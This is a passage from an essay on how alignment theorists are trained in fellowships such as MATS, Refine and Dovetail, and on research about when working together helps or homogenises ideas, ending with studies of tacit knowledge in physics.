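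It is also hard for participants to judge the size of an effect. The median fellow said that having a research manager had helped them get 10 per cent more done and had gained them ten productive hours. But even in an eight-week programme, 10 per cent of the working time would be 32 hours. The two answers may measure slightly different things, but neither looks reliable.

Research taste is especially hard to rate. Suppose a fellow brings her mentor ten ideas in the first week and he likes two, then she brings ten more in the last week and he likes seven. She will naturally feel that her taste has improved, and he will probably agree, but she may have learned only what he likes. Decisive experiments would eventually show which it was, but alignment theory has few of them, so a rise in self-rated taste could reflect either better judgement or greater deference.

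The mentors were enthusiastic too. They assessed 56 fellows and thought that 77 per cent could publish a first-author paper at a top conference within a year, and that 41 per cent could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team. These were forecasts by people who had chosen and supervised the fellows. Both measures also suit experimentalists better than theorists, who may not be aiming for a conference paper or a company job. Interpretability was the subject of 52 per cent of the final presentations, so we can learn little about the cohort's theorists from averages for the whole cohort.

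### What alumni said in 2025

The unsigned analysis of MATS data also covers a survey from the third quarter of 2025, which 123 former fellows answered. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned greater research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. According to the analysis, alumni named skill less often than connections and credentials. That is true if you add the last three answers together, but skill was the most common single answer.

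Former fellows chose whether to respond, and according to the analysis, successful and engaged people were more likely to. Their answers still suggest that a cohort has benefits besides teaching. A reference from Demski, which a young theorist could hardly get by working alone, may make it easier for her to get a grant for another year of work, whether or not ten weeks with him made her a better theorist.

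MATS also reports good career results. In its call for applications for summer 2026, it said that 80 per cent of alumni who finished before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. But that figure would include someone who came to study agent foundations and left to run experiments at an AI company.

None of these figures separates theorists from everyone else. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a grant-maker's explanation of his support for another fellowship, estimates that about half of the technical research at MATS is basic, but this half includes interpretability and model evaluations as well as agent foundations. The theorists must therefore be a minority, and their results could be much better or worse than the average without anyone noticing.

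### Refine: a cohort without specialist mentors

Adam Shimi designed Refine because he thought programmes such as MATS would not produce enough new approaches. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he called MATS an "accelerated PhD", which trains more people for existing agendas. Newcomers who learn the field from a mentor absorb the mentor's way of seeing the problem and then find it hard to see it any other way. But those who start alone get almost no feedback, so Shimi wanted to provide it without also giving them an agenda.

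Shimi's solution was a generalist mentor who understands the alignment problem well and can see some merit and some faults in almost any approach. He took this role himself. For two weeks, participants studied the history and philosophy of science and discussed how people come to know anything about alignment. They then had ten weeks to develop ideas of their own. Whenever a participant brought him an idea, the two of them discussed its assumptions, interesting parts and failings. If they saw a good way to take it further, the participant explored the questions it had raised. Otherwise, the participant wrote it up and started on another.

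Suppose a participant proposed that an agent should trust its successor as depositors trust a bank, because outsiders can inspect and punish it. A specialist in Löb's theorem might try to restate this in terms of proofs. Shimi could have asked instead what the comparison assumes, for example that the inspectors understand what they inspect. If the participant could say how a weak inspector might check a much cleverer successor, she would have a new question to pursue. Otherwise, she would write down why the idea had failed.

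The only cohort ran from August to October 2022, with five participants. Four were from continental Europe and one was from Southeast Asia. Two knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a good deal on their own, and one was fairly new to it. Linda Linsefors, later a mentor at AFFINE, was one of the five.

Shimi had wanted the five participants to develop radically different agendas, but Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* reports that none did. Two were pursuing their own research bets, but these were fairly close to established approaches. One was still working out an agenda, another had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the last felt they needed more training before working on alignment directly. Together they had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. All five said they would highly recommend the programme and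 that it had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise.

Shimi blamed the design. He had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so he was unlikely to attract linguists or sociologists. He thought each participant needed to improve in at least one quality the work demanded, such as generating ideas or coping with the material and emotional difficulties of independent research. He also wished he had given them a brief overview of existing research and spent more time early on looking for flaws in models of alignment. Because they lacked that grounding, he had to spend much of his time as mentor working out how their ideas related to the problem.

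Shimi decided not to run another cohort, partly because doing it properly would take more effort. By then, MATS and other programmes were also training conceptual researchers, though he doubted that MATS would reach people from very different backgrounds. But he mainly doubted the goal itself, because training people to find new directions leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to the next generation. He thought he had a way to work on that question himself, and that he was doing a worse job of field-building than most field-builders he knew.

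These are sensible reasons to stop, but the result is weak evidence about whether generalist mentors work. If each participant had a 10 per cent chance of developing a radically new agenda, which would be remarkably high for a three-month course, the chance that all five would fail would be 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. Even with a 30 per cent chance each, it would be 17 per cent. Shimi also did the count a few weeks after the programme ended, and a radically new agenda takes much longer than that to develop. Refine does show that removing the specialist mentor is not enough to make newcomers' ideas radically different, particularly if the newcomers have all been reading the same websites.

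### Dovetail: one mentor and four projects

Alex Altair's group, Dovetail, is better evidence about theory because all its fellows worked on agent foundations. In Dovetail's report on a fellowship it advertised in September 2024, Altair wrote that he accepted three of 14 applicants. A fourth fellow continued from an earlier project of his. Altair rejected some applicants because they knew too little mathematics, and others because they were too advanced for him to help.

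The fellowship lasted about three months. The fellows wote four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results, and two setting out ideas they had not yet formalised. They published no papers. Altair said they had needed most of the time to get up to speed. The same had happened in his earlier project, with a mostly different group. He thought useful results in agent foundations seem to take longer than three months, though he wondered whether a more skilled leader could have got some sooner.

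The fellows chose their own hours, so their three months amounted to only about six weeks of full-time work each. By mid-February, Altair had spent about $24,000 on wages at $25 an hour, which pays for about 960 hours, or 240 for each fellow. A MATS fellow who works 40 hours a week reaches the same total after six of her ten weeks. If theorists at MATS need as long to learn the subject, they have about a month left for their own research.

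Altair had let the fellows choose the projects that interested them most, and all four chose different ones, so they collaborated less and he could not keep up with the technical details of every project. He later thought that some of them would have been just as happy working on something together. This is a drawback of giving fellows the kind of freedom Ngo offers, although Altair would have found that freedom easier to manage with one fellow than with four. The fellows did start meeting on their own initiative to read papers and textbooks together, and he thought this worked very well.

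He extended the fellowship by four months, then looked for longer commitments. Dovetail (2025) used a grant from ARIA to offer ten-week places that could be extended to a full year, in a group of roughly four to six people. As that cohort ended, Dovetail announced a series of talks by the fellows. One fellow, Santiago Cifuentes, had extended a recent result, which is roughly that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its world. His version also covers agents whose choices are partly random and worlds they can only partly observe. This is real progress, but other people had already made the question precise, and a newcomer can make progress on such a question much sooner than on one nobody has stated.

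### Do fellows take on their mentors' views?

In 2023, MATS replied to critics who feared that programmes like it were filling the field with people who deferred to their mentors. It told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how their mentor sees the field without assuming the mentor is right. A month into the in-person programme, each fellow had to write a plan explaining which danger from AI their project addressed and how it would help. Fellows spent far more time with each other than with mentors, and organisers mixed people from different streams in housing and discussion groups. Several fellows had changed mentors when their interests diverged.

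The plan is probably the best of these measures, because it makes a fellow write down assumptions she might otherwise absorb without noticing. But it comes early for a theorist, who may not yet be able to state her question. Fellows can also change mentors, so they can disagree with one and stay in the programme, though MATS did not say how many had tried.

A harder problem is that fellows may already agree on much before they arrive. Mentors choose people who suit their projects, and fellows apply to mentors whose work they already like. At the time, MATS recruited mostly from AI safety and effective altruism communities, as Refine had. Two fellows from different streams could argue often about interpretability and still share the background assumptions that Benson-Tilsen worries about.

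Some mentors try not to impose a direction. Lee Sharkey, who studies how to decompose neural networks, has a stream on the autumn 2026 theory track of MATS. He promises not to tell fellows what to work on, because he has found that people do good research when the direction motivates them, though he would like every project to draw at least loosely on his group's method. Fellows may welcome this, since he can help with that method most.

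One reader of the organisers' reply thought they were worrying about the wrong thing. He argued that newcomers who learn mainly from each other repeat beginners' mistakes, so they should defer more at first, and the field needs mentors who are willing to teach. The organisers answered that they had tried to prevent both too much deference and too little, by selecting people who could absorb a mentor's views and then putting them among peers who would question those views. Learning a mentor's views before questioning them seems right for theory, because it is hard to criticise Demski's assumptions about trust usefully before you can follow his proofs.

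Another critic wrote an open letter asking MATS to teach much more philosophy of science. He argued that a PhD student can learn good judgement from an adviser over several years, but a fellow has only months, and mentors' own judgement varies. The organisers replied that they had already run workshops on research strategy, including how to break problems down and choose an approach, and planned more. They also planned workshops on originality, but said they did not want to maximise it. The critic did not want that either, because he thought five to seven conceptual approaches to alignment, perhaps fewer, would be enough for the whole field. He therefore did not much mind if fellows adopted an existing agenda, provided it was scientifically sound. Shimi wanted far more approaches and would have seen this as a failure.

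### Is ten weeks long enough?

Wentworth estimated that he would have needed closer to a year to train his 2022 teams properly, and Altair's experience suggests something similar. MATS doesn't really dispute this. It says on its theory page that theory usually takes longer than empirical work to produce results, and that it expects many fellows to continue refining their work after the programme.

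MATS pays some of its fellows to continue their research after the main programme. This extension lasted four months in 2023, and now provides six to twelve months of further funding and mentorship. In recent cohorts, MATS has accepted about 80 per cent of the fellows who applied for it. With the longest extension, a theorist gets more than 14 months in all, which meets Wentworth's estimate.

MATS reserves extensions for fellows who have demonstrated strong research potential, but a theorist who applies after ten weeks may have little to show beyond a clearer description of her confusion. A fellow who has slightly generalised her mentor's theorem will look more productive, so the prospect of an extension may encourage people to choose easier problems. The high acceptance rate is reassuring, but it doesn't count anyone who decided not to apply because she had nothing to present.

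Dovetail's ten-week places had the same weakness, since its leaders also had to decide early whom to keep for the year. But they could at least discuss a fellow's half-formed ideas with her every week. A programme with 120 fellows has to rely more on reports from mentors and on written work, and it could easily reward work that looks finished.

MATS could avoid some of this by admitting a few theorists for a year from the start. But it would risk paying for a year of work by someone who turned out to be unsuited to it, and each year-long place would use money and mentoring that could have gone to several shorter ones. In 2023–24, 95 per cent of mentors said taking on one more fellow would take time away from their own projects.

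### Should established academics come instead?

*What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a 2023 dialogue between three researchers, proposes a "Reverse MATS" for the many young people in the field who have read a great deal about alignment but have no mentor. Each would go to work, perhaps as a research assistant, for an experienced academic who knows nothing about alignment but works in a subject such as information theory or complexity science. The two would look for a connection between their subjects.

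The academic would bring years of expertise that no ten-week course can provide. The assistant would know about mistakes that alignment researchers have already made, such as assuming that a trained AI system will pursue the goal its designers rewarded in training. People in the field have heard many times that it may not, but a brilliant newcomer could build a whole theory on that assumption before finding out.

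The proposal would also reach people whom ordinary cohorts turn away. Altair rejected applicants who were too advanced for him to help, and such people might do better with an assistant than with a mentor. In 2023, MATS said that about 10 per cent of its fellows were postdoctoral researchers and that it wanted more.

The participants in the dialogue thought senior academics would not answer an open call, so somebody would have to approach them one by one. Money would not persuade these academics, who would need to see that the problem was interesting and that their own methods could make progress on it. The participants also knew of no introduction that an academic could use to justify such a project to colleagues. One participant thought workshops and conferences would matter more than the assistants.

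Another worried that academics would treat "alignment" as a new name for whatever they already studied. An assistant is badly placed to prevent this, because she would have to tell the eminent professor who employs her that his theorem about trust doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust an AI system. A commenter thought the field should worry less about relevance at this stage, because Darwin and Faraday explored widely before anyone had a theory. That is a reasonable argument for letting academics follow their curiosity, but they can already study agency without an assistant from the alignment field.

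The dialogue's best example is Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how models learn. One participant believed that Murfet worked in a related area and had some interest in alignment before he got involved, so he was an easier case than most. Murfet mentored at MATS in winter 2023–24, and the autumn 2026 theory track includes a stream on applying singular learning theory to AI safety. Its mentors do not expect applicants to know the theory.

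## Does company improve new ideas or make them alike?

The four arrangements differ in how early and how often other people hear a theorist's idea. Those who favour company expect colleagues to catch her mistakes and supply knowledge she lacks, as Christiano's did at MIRI's first workshop. Those wary of it expect colleagues to pull a fragile idea towards what the group already believes, which is why Wentworth forbids his facilitators to steer. Benson-Tilsen fears that theorists with separate agendas have borrowed the same assumptions.

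Talking with others can both improve a group's ideas and make them alike. Suppose four theorists have different hunches about when an agent should trust its successor. If they talk every day, they may quickly find that one hunch conflicts with Löb's theorem. They may also all start describing trust as a kind of forecast, because the most articulate of them does. Dropping the bad hunch saves somebody months of work, but the shared description may reduce the group's several ideas to one.

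No study appears to have measured either effect among alignment theorists. The evidence comes from simulations, puzzle-solving experiments with volunteers, and the careers and publications of scientists in much larger fields.

### How sharing results can mislead a group

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Kevin Zollman (2007) gives an example in which four medical researchers lose a good treatment because they tell each other too much. They have an old treatment, which they understand well, and a new one that may be better or worse. They can find out which only by trying the new one. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and each uses the treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two try the new one.

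Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both experiments go badly. A bad result has a 40 per cent chance if the new treatment is better and a 60 per cent chance if it is worse, so each one multiplies a researcher's odds that it is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The most optimistic researcher starts with odds of 0.66/0.34, or 1.94. The two results lower her odds to 0.86, a probability of 0.46. All four researchers now prefer the old treatment, so nobody will run the experiment that could correct the mistake. When the new treatment is better, two bad results occur 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If the optimist had seen only her own result, she would still have put the probability at about 0.56 and tried again.

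Zollman's example ends after one round, but we can continue it by assuming that a good result counts for the new treatment as strongly as a bad one counts against it, and that each result has a 60 per cent chance of being good if the treatment is better. In that case, a researcher who gives up after seeing k more bad results than good ones will eventually do so with probability (2/3)ᵏ. If all four researchers share everything, they give up when their combined results include two more bad than good, so they lose the better treatment (2/3)², or 44 per cent, of the time. If the two who favour it work in isolation, one gives up with probability 4/9 and the other, who needs only one more bad result than good, with probability 2/3. Both give up only 30 per cent of the time. But the two sceptics then never hear about the treatment, even when it works.

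In the full simulations, researchers start with random beliefs and see only their own results and those of their neighbours in a network. Zollman compared a ring, in which everyone has two neighbours, with a wheel, which adds one person connected to everybody, and a complete network, in which everyone sees everyone's results. He ran each 10,000 times, stopping when either everyone had chosen the old method or everyone was more than 99.99 per cent sure of the new one. The ring settled on the better method most often but took the longest, while the complete network was the fastest and settled on the better method least often.

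He then tried every possible network of three to six researchers and found much the same trade-off. In four of the five most reliable networks of six, removing any single link would have split the group in two. In a sparse network, an unlucky run of results reaches only a few people, so somebody elsewhere is usually still testing the better method, but good results also spread slowly.

### When the effect disappears

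Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with a much wider range of settings. In Zollman's simulations, the old method succeeded 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent.

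Larger groups also had less to gain from sparse networks. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better method 99.12 per cent of the time and the ring always found it, but the complete network took an average of 20 rounds and the ring took 1,977. Sparse networks were never less reliable, but they were noticeably more reliable only when learning was difficult, with few researchers, little data in each round and two methods that were hard to tell apart. When learning was easy, they were just slower.

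This is strange advice because it tells people to share less when they have the least evidence. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that other remedies would work without limiting what people share. Researchers could be more stubborn, keep exploring methods they think are worse, or demand more data before they judge.

In the example of the four medical researchers, suppose the two who favour the new treatment agree to run five experiments each before anyone draws a conclusion, and then everyone shares results as before. The chance of losing the better treatment falls from 44 to 33 per cent, and the sceptics still learn the results.

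### Is alignment theory in the narrow range?

Alignment theory meets the conditions better than most sciences do. Its few dozen researchers are spread over many agendas, so most agendas have only a handful. A theorist may get only a few informative results in a year. Nobody knows how much the agendas differ in promise, but able people have disagreed about them for over a decade, which suggests that the results so far haven't made clear which agendas are more promising.

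The model fits the field less well in other ways. Zollman's researchers choose between two existing methods, whereas a theorist often has to invent the option she wants to test. Zollman's researchers also agree about what each result means, but when Soares studied Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the two disagreed about the value of the same theorems. A disappointing theorem will not discourage a whole field if its members interpret it so differently.

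Opinions may spread more easily than results. Theorists tell each other that a direction is promising or hopeless, often without sharing the experience that led them to think so. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025), a review of research on how networks affect belief, uses a bag of red and blue marbles to show what can go wrong. Three people before you have each drawn three marbles and announced that the bag contains mostly red. You draw two blue and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, so her marbles and yours together are either tied or mostly red. The other two announcements push you a little further towards red, so you say "red" too. The next person reasons in the same way, and your two blue marbles have no effect on what the group believes.

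Everyone in this story is rational, but the group can settle on the wrong colour even when its marbles, taken together, favour the right one. Laboratory groups make this mistake roughly as the theory predicts. They do better when somebody ignores the others and announces what her own draw suggests, because the people after her then learn something new.

The marble example suggests that theorists should share more detail, whereas Zollman's ring suggests that they should share less. A theorist who tells a colleague "I spent two months on weaker logics, and each successor still needed weaker axioms than the last" gives her evidence, like the marble drawn from the bag, while "Logic is a dead end" gives her only a conclusion. The case for withholding actual results is weak in a field this small. For example, it is hard to see what anyone gained from the long delay in publishing Sawin and Demski's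 theorem.

### Copying a position or borrowing a skill

Zollman's model also leaves out ideas that neither collaborator would have had alone, which are the main thing people hope to get from collaborating. The simulation in *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) allows for such ideas. Sixteen problem solvers look for the highest point on a surface with many peaks, where height represents the quality of a solution. Each can see the squares next to her own and a few more distant ones that match her particular skill. She moves to the highest square she can see, and gets stuck on a minor peak if she can't see anything higher.

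She can copy her most successful colleague by jumping to that colleague's position, or she can collaborate by staying where she is while her colleagues use their skills to tell her about the ground around her. On a surface with many peaks, groups that only copied crowded together too soon, so their best solution was worse than that of the same number of people searching separately. Groups that mostly collaborated found a better one.

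The best network depended on whether people copied each other or collaborated. When they only copied, a line, in which each person knows at most two others, did better than a complete network, because more contact moved people to the same place. When they always collaborated, the complete network did better, because more contact showed them more of the area they were already exploring.

Suppose a theorist thinks an agent should trust a successor whose mistakes it could recognise afterwards. A colleague who knows cryptography might ask whether she has considered a successor that chooses mistakes that are hard to recognise. She keeps her idea and now has a case to test it on. If he instead tells her that calibration is a better approach, he is inviting her to replace her idea with his.

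Wentworth's ban on suggestions would rule out both remarks. The ban is still sensible while a theorist's hunch is vague, although the simulation makes it look too strict. The simulated problem solvers know the height of a square as soon as they see it, and a theorist at that stage can't judge an idea that quickly.

Collaboration on this scale has worked at least once in mathematics. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked readers of his blog for a combinatorial proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which he had been unable to find. Akçakır and colleagues recount that he declared success after six weeks and nearly 1,000 comments, from people who ranged from schoolteachers to a fellow winner of the Fields Medal. But mathematicians had already proved the theorem by other methods, so every participant knew what they were looking for and could check a proposed step. Theorists could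 try the same thing once they have a conjecture about trust, but deciding what "trust" should mean would be much harder to crowdsource.

### Experiments on working together and apart

Psychologists have known for decades that people who brainstorm together produce fewer ideas than the same number working separately. In 1987 Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe ran a series of experiments to find out whether people in groups make less effort, fear criticism, or lose ideas while waiting to speak. Waiting turned out to be the main problem. In the most telling experiment, the members of each group of four sat in separate rooms, and some had to wait whenever a light showed that another member was talking. Even when they couldn't hear each other, those who had to take turns produced roughly half as many ideas as those who could speak whenever they liked.

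An alignment theorist rarely needs a longer list of ideas, and the volunteers worked on everyday topics for only a few minutes at a time. But having to wait to speak could be worse for her than for them, because a half-formed thought about trust takes effort to hold in mind and she may lose it while a colleague finishes a different point. An easy remedy is for everyone to write for half an hour before anyone speaks. A facilitated pair also avoids most of the problem, because only one of them is trying to develop an idea.

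Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, tested how often people should compare their work. They put volunteers into groups of three and gave each person a map of 25 cities and 17 attempts to find the shortest route through them all. They randomly chose whether the members of each group saw each other's routes after every attempt, every third attempt or never.

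| Contact within the group | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33.3% | 21.4 |
| Every third attempt | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 |

Constant contact did clearly worse than occasional contact at finding the best route, but the gap on that measure between occasional contact and none could easily be chance. On the average quality of all the routes people tried, occasional and constant contact did about equally well, and people who never saw each other's work did worse. Occasional contact was the only arrangement that did well on both measures.

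Even the person with the best route in her group learned from worse ones. After some time apart, the others' routes often contained correct stretches that hers lacked, and she could adopt these and keep the rest of her route. When the three were in constant contact, their routes had usually become too similar for her to learn much from the others.

Bernstein and colleagues then added a button that let people reload their own best route. The three kinds of group now found the shortest route 39.1, 39.3 and 38.1 per cent of the time, so the benefit of occasional contact had disappeared. People with a saved route stayed close to it and explored less when they were alone. A theorist can stay too close to her own draft in the same way. If she spends a month away from her colleagues polishing the definition she brought to the last meeting, she will have nothing new to show them.

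The volunteers could see how long every route was, so they always knew whether they were making progress. Alignment theorists have no comparable measure of progress. In Boston University's *Taking a Breather from Teamwork Produces the Best Results at Work*, one of the researchers called the task "very stylized" and suspected that breaks would matter even more in face-to-face meetings, where people like to defer to their friends or their boss. This is only his instinct, but theorists may well defer in the same way when someone famous in their field is in the room.

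Experiments on larger networks have had conflicting results. For *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts ran 256 web experiments with groups of 16, and networks that spread information quickly did better. Zollman's review lists this among the studies in which limiting information sometimes helped, but Akçakır and colleagues cite it as finding the opposite. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* also cites it as finding the opposite, and used simulations to show that either kind of network can do better, depending on how its members learn from each other. In a data science competition described in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, the groups with slower networks did better in every trial.

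One experiment bears on the testimony about workshops and cohorts. *To connect or not to connect (and if so, to whom)?*, written by the researchers who ran it, reports that teams arranged in a sparse ring tended to produce better and more varied ideas than fully connected teams. But people in the fully connected teams tended to be more confident and more satisfied. If theorists are similar, they might rate a month of constant conversation highly even if it made their ideas worse.

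### Do smaller teams produce more original papers?

The best-known study of team size seems to favour working alone. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) analysed more than 42 million papers from 1954 to 2014, along with patents and software. *Nature* published a version of it in 2019.

They used an index to measure how far each paper displaced the work it built on. Among all later papers that cite either the paper or something in its reference list, the index is the share that cite only the paper, minus the share that cite both the paper and at least one of its references. It ranges from 1, if all of these later papers cite only the paper, to −1, if they all cite it along with at least one of its references.

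Wu and colleagues found that papers by larger teams scored lower on disruption. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the 5 per cent most cited, but 72 per cent more likely to write one among the 5 per cent most disruptive. About two thirds of the effect of team size remained when they compared papers by the same scientist and controlled for their content. Small teams also tended to build on older and less popular work.

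The index is seriously flawed because it depends on the length of the reference list. Suppose that anyone who cites a paper has a 5 per cent chance of also citing any particular one of its references, independently of the others. If the paper has five references, 77 per cent of those who cite it will cite none of them (0.95⁵). If it has 30, only 21 per cent will (0.95³⁰). If we ignore later papers that cite only the references, the same work would score about 0.55 with the short list and −0.57 with the long one.

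Larger teams cite more references. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, examined about 47 million papers and randomly deleted references from those by larger teams until all the teams had similar numbers of references. Disruption then rose with team size. It also rose on a new index that scores each reference separately and averages the results. In their tests on six sets of recognised breakthroughs, including Nobel Prize papers, the new index identified the breakthroughs more consistently than the old one.

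Their preprint came out only this month, and an earlier reanalysis, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), was more cautious. It also found that disruption rose with team size after corrections, but teams of two and teams of 25 differed by only 0.09 standard deviations, which is too little to justify choosing one team size over another. Comparing papers by the same scientist doesn't support the original result either, if the papers with more co-authors also have longer reference lists. The finding that small teams use older and less popular sources is less affected by this criticism, but it doesn't show that their ideas were better.

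Counting authors is also a poor way to find out who had the idea. A database would record the draft paper from MIRI's first workshop as the work of a team of four, although Christiano arrived with the central idea. Most alignment theorists are choosing whether to work alone, in pairs or in threes before there is a paper, and none of these studies can measure what happens at that stage.

### What happens when colleagues disappear

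It is hard to tell whether good colleagues make people productive, because productive people attract good colleagues. In a 2012 study, the economist Fabian Waldinger got around this by studying the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically suspect scholars from German universities, which began in 1933 and had nothing to do with how well a department was working. About 18 per cent of mathematics professors lost their posts within two years. Waldinger compared physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed in departments that lost colleagues with those in departments that did not. He found no sign that losing colleagues made people publish less or do less influential work, even when the colleagues were outstanding.

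This is the closest study to alignment theory, since it includes mathematicians, and it counts against the idea that a theorist benefits just from having brilliant colleagues nearby. But German professors in 1933 had finished their training, belonged to large disciplines with shared standards and could write to experts elsewhere. A newcomer to alignment theory may have none of these advantages. The study also measured output rather than originality, so it can't show whether the remaining professors' ideas became more or less alike.

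Unlike Waldinger, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found a loss. Their 2010 study covered 112 leading life scientists who had died prematurely and unexpectedly. After these deaths, co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent on average and did not recover. The closeness of a co-author's subject to the dead scientist's mattered most, and physical distance mattered less.

These findings are compatible if people benefit mainly from colleagues who work on the same ideas, wherever they are. The life sciences depend on laboratories, grants and large joint projects, so the figure of 5 to 8 per cent may have little relevance to two theorists working together. The importance of a shared subject is more likely to carry over to alignment theory. It suggests that an office of five theorists with unrelated agendas will help each of them less than its rent implies. One correspondent who understands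 the problem could help more, though in a field this small there may be only one or two such people in the world.

### When to work alone and when to meet

Together, the findings favour working apart first, meeting at intervals and settling on a common approach late. Diehl and Stroebe's results suggest people should write down their ideas before they talk. The route-finding experiment suggests they should then compare their work occasionally, with enough time apart to produce something different. In one version of the simulation by Akçakır and colleagues, groups collaborated for several rounds before anyone copied, and this gave them both a high peak and a high average.

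The problem solvers in this simulation all start in different places and stay there while lending each other skills. So although its groups talk from the very beginning, the simulation doesn't contradict the others. Theorists who began with a joint discussion of what "trust" means, by contrast, would all start from wherever the discussion ended.

For the successor problem, a reasonable sequence would begin with each theorist spending a few weeks alone and writing two pages, however confused, on what she thinks trust requires. She would then work through her pages with a facilitator until she had a rough definition. The group would meet only after everyone had done this, and each person would use her own skills to look for cases that the others' definitions get wrong. They would separate again before deciding whose definition was best. If they chose one, at least one person should keep working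 on another for an agreed time, as the two optimistic researchers did with their five experiments each.

The simulations don't show how to choose the best idea, because their problem solvers can all see which solution scores highest and copy it at the end. Alignment theorists would have to rely on their judgement, so they have more reason to delay the choice and less reason to make it unanimous.

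The research also doesn't show how many weeks should pass between meetings. In the route-finding experiment, contact helped because people had made new attempts since they last met. An hour a week with a mentor could therefore be occasional contact for a fellow who tries three approaches between meetings, but closer to constant contact for one who needs a month to try a single approach. The slower fellow might do better to book the next meeting when she has something to show.

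## How unwritten research skill is passed on

A newcomer who meets her mentor for an hour a week usually hopes to get answers to her questions and also to learn how he judges which problems deserve a month of work. He probably can't explain that judgment well enough to write it down, which may be why they need to meet.

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, gave the standard account of this kind of knowledge, which he summarized by saying that we can know more than we can tell. In a paper for physicists, he distinguished the things we attend to from the things we know only by relying on them while attending to something else. A cyclist attends to the road while relying on small corrections of balance that she couldn't describe. A logician checking a proof attends to the argument while relying on a sense of where mistakes usually occur.

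Polanyi thought people find research problems in the same way. In a passage quoted in Rekveld's *more Meno*, Polanyi says that to see a problem is to see something hidden. A researcher has an inkling of how some facts that nobody understands might fit together, and the problem is a good one if the inkling is true. This raises the puzzle in Plato's *Meno* that you have no need to search for what you already know and wouldn't recognise what you don't. Polanyi's answer, quoted by Mars Hill Audio, was that researchers use a "gradient of deepening coherence" to decide where to start, which way to turn and when to stop.

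Theorists often describe their work like this, but a mistaken theory can also seem more coherent the longer somebody works on it. A chemist with a mistaken theory will eventually find the wrong substance in the flask, whereas someone with a mistaken theory of trust may never get a result that so clearly contradicts it.

Polanyi thought people learned this kind of skill through apprenticeship. In a passage quoted in Front Porch Republic, he says that an apprentice who watches and imitates a master unconsciously picks up the rules of the art, including some that the master doesn't know he follows. The apprentice must trust the master at first because she can't yet judge his methods. Benson-Tilsen warns theorists against this kind of trust. If Polanyi is right, newcomers can't avoid it altogether, because deferring for a while is how they learn to judge methods for themselves.

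### A laser nobody could build from instructions

The sociologist Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge among physicists. In *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), he followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built such a laser could build the simplest version in a few days.

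Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and later interviewed their North American sources. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, sent someone to work there, or had someone from there come to work with them. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser failed.

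One reason was that the builders did not know which details mattered. One laboratory received equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought collaboration could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 here.

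Some scientists also withheld information. They answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors missed whatever they didn't know to ask about. The laboratory that helped the others most was well ahead of them and had little to lose by sharing.

### What a week in Moscow supplied

In a later study, Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, described a measurement that physicists outside Russia had failed to repeat for about 20 years. The quality factor, Q, of a crystal measures how slowly its vibrations die away. If the crystal vibrates f times a second, the size of the vibration falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value in

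Q/(πf) seconds.

A team at Moscow State University had reported quality factors (Q) of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire. At 40,000 vibrations a second, roughly the frequency of the small crystals in these experiments, that means a decay time of about 53 minutes. Until the summer of 1999, nobody elsewhere had measured a Q above about 5 × 10⁷, which means a decay time of less than seven minutes.

The experimenters hang the crystal in a loop of thread, make it vibrate and time the decay. Any energy that leaks into the thread or the clamp makes Q look too low. In 1998, members of a Glasgow University group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They did not measure a high Q in either place. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group tried 20 ways of suspending it over three weeks, but never measured a Q above about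 2 × 10⁷. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said.

The Glasgow group still believed the Russian visitor because they had watched him work. He returned in 1999 with another crystal, and after spending 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, they measured a Q of more than 10⁸. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

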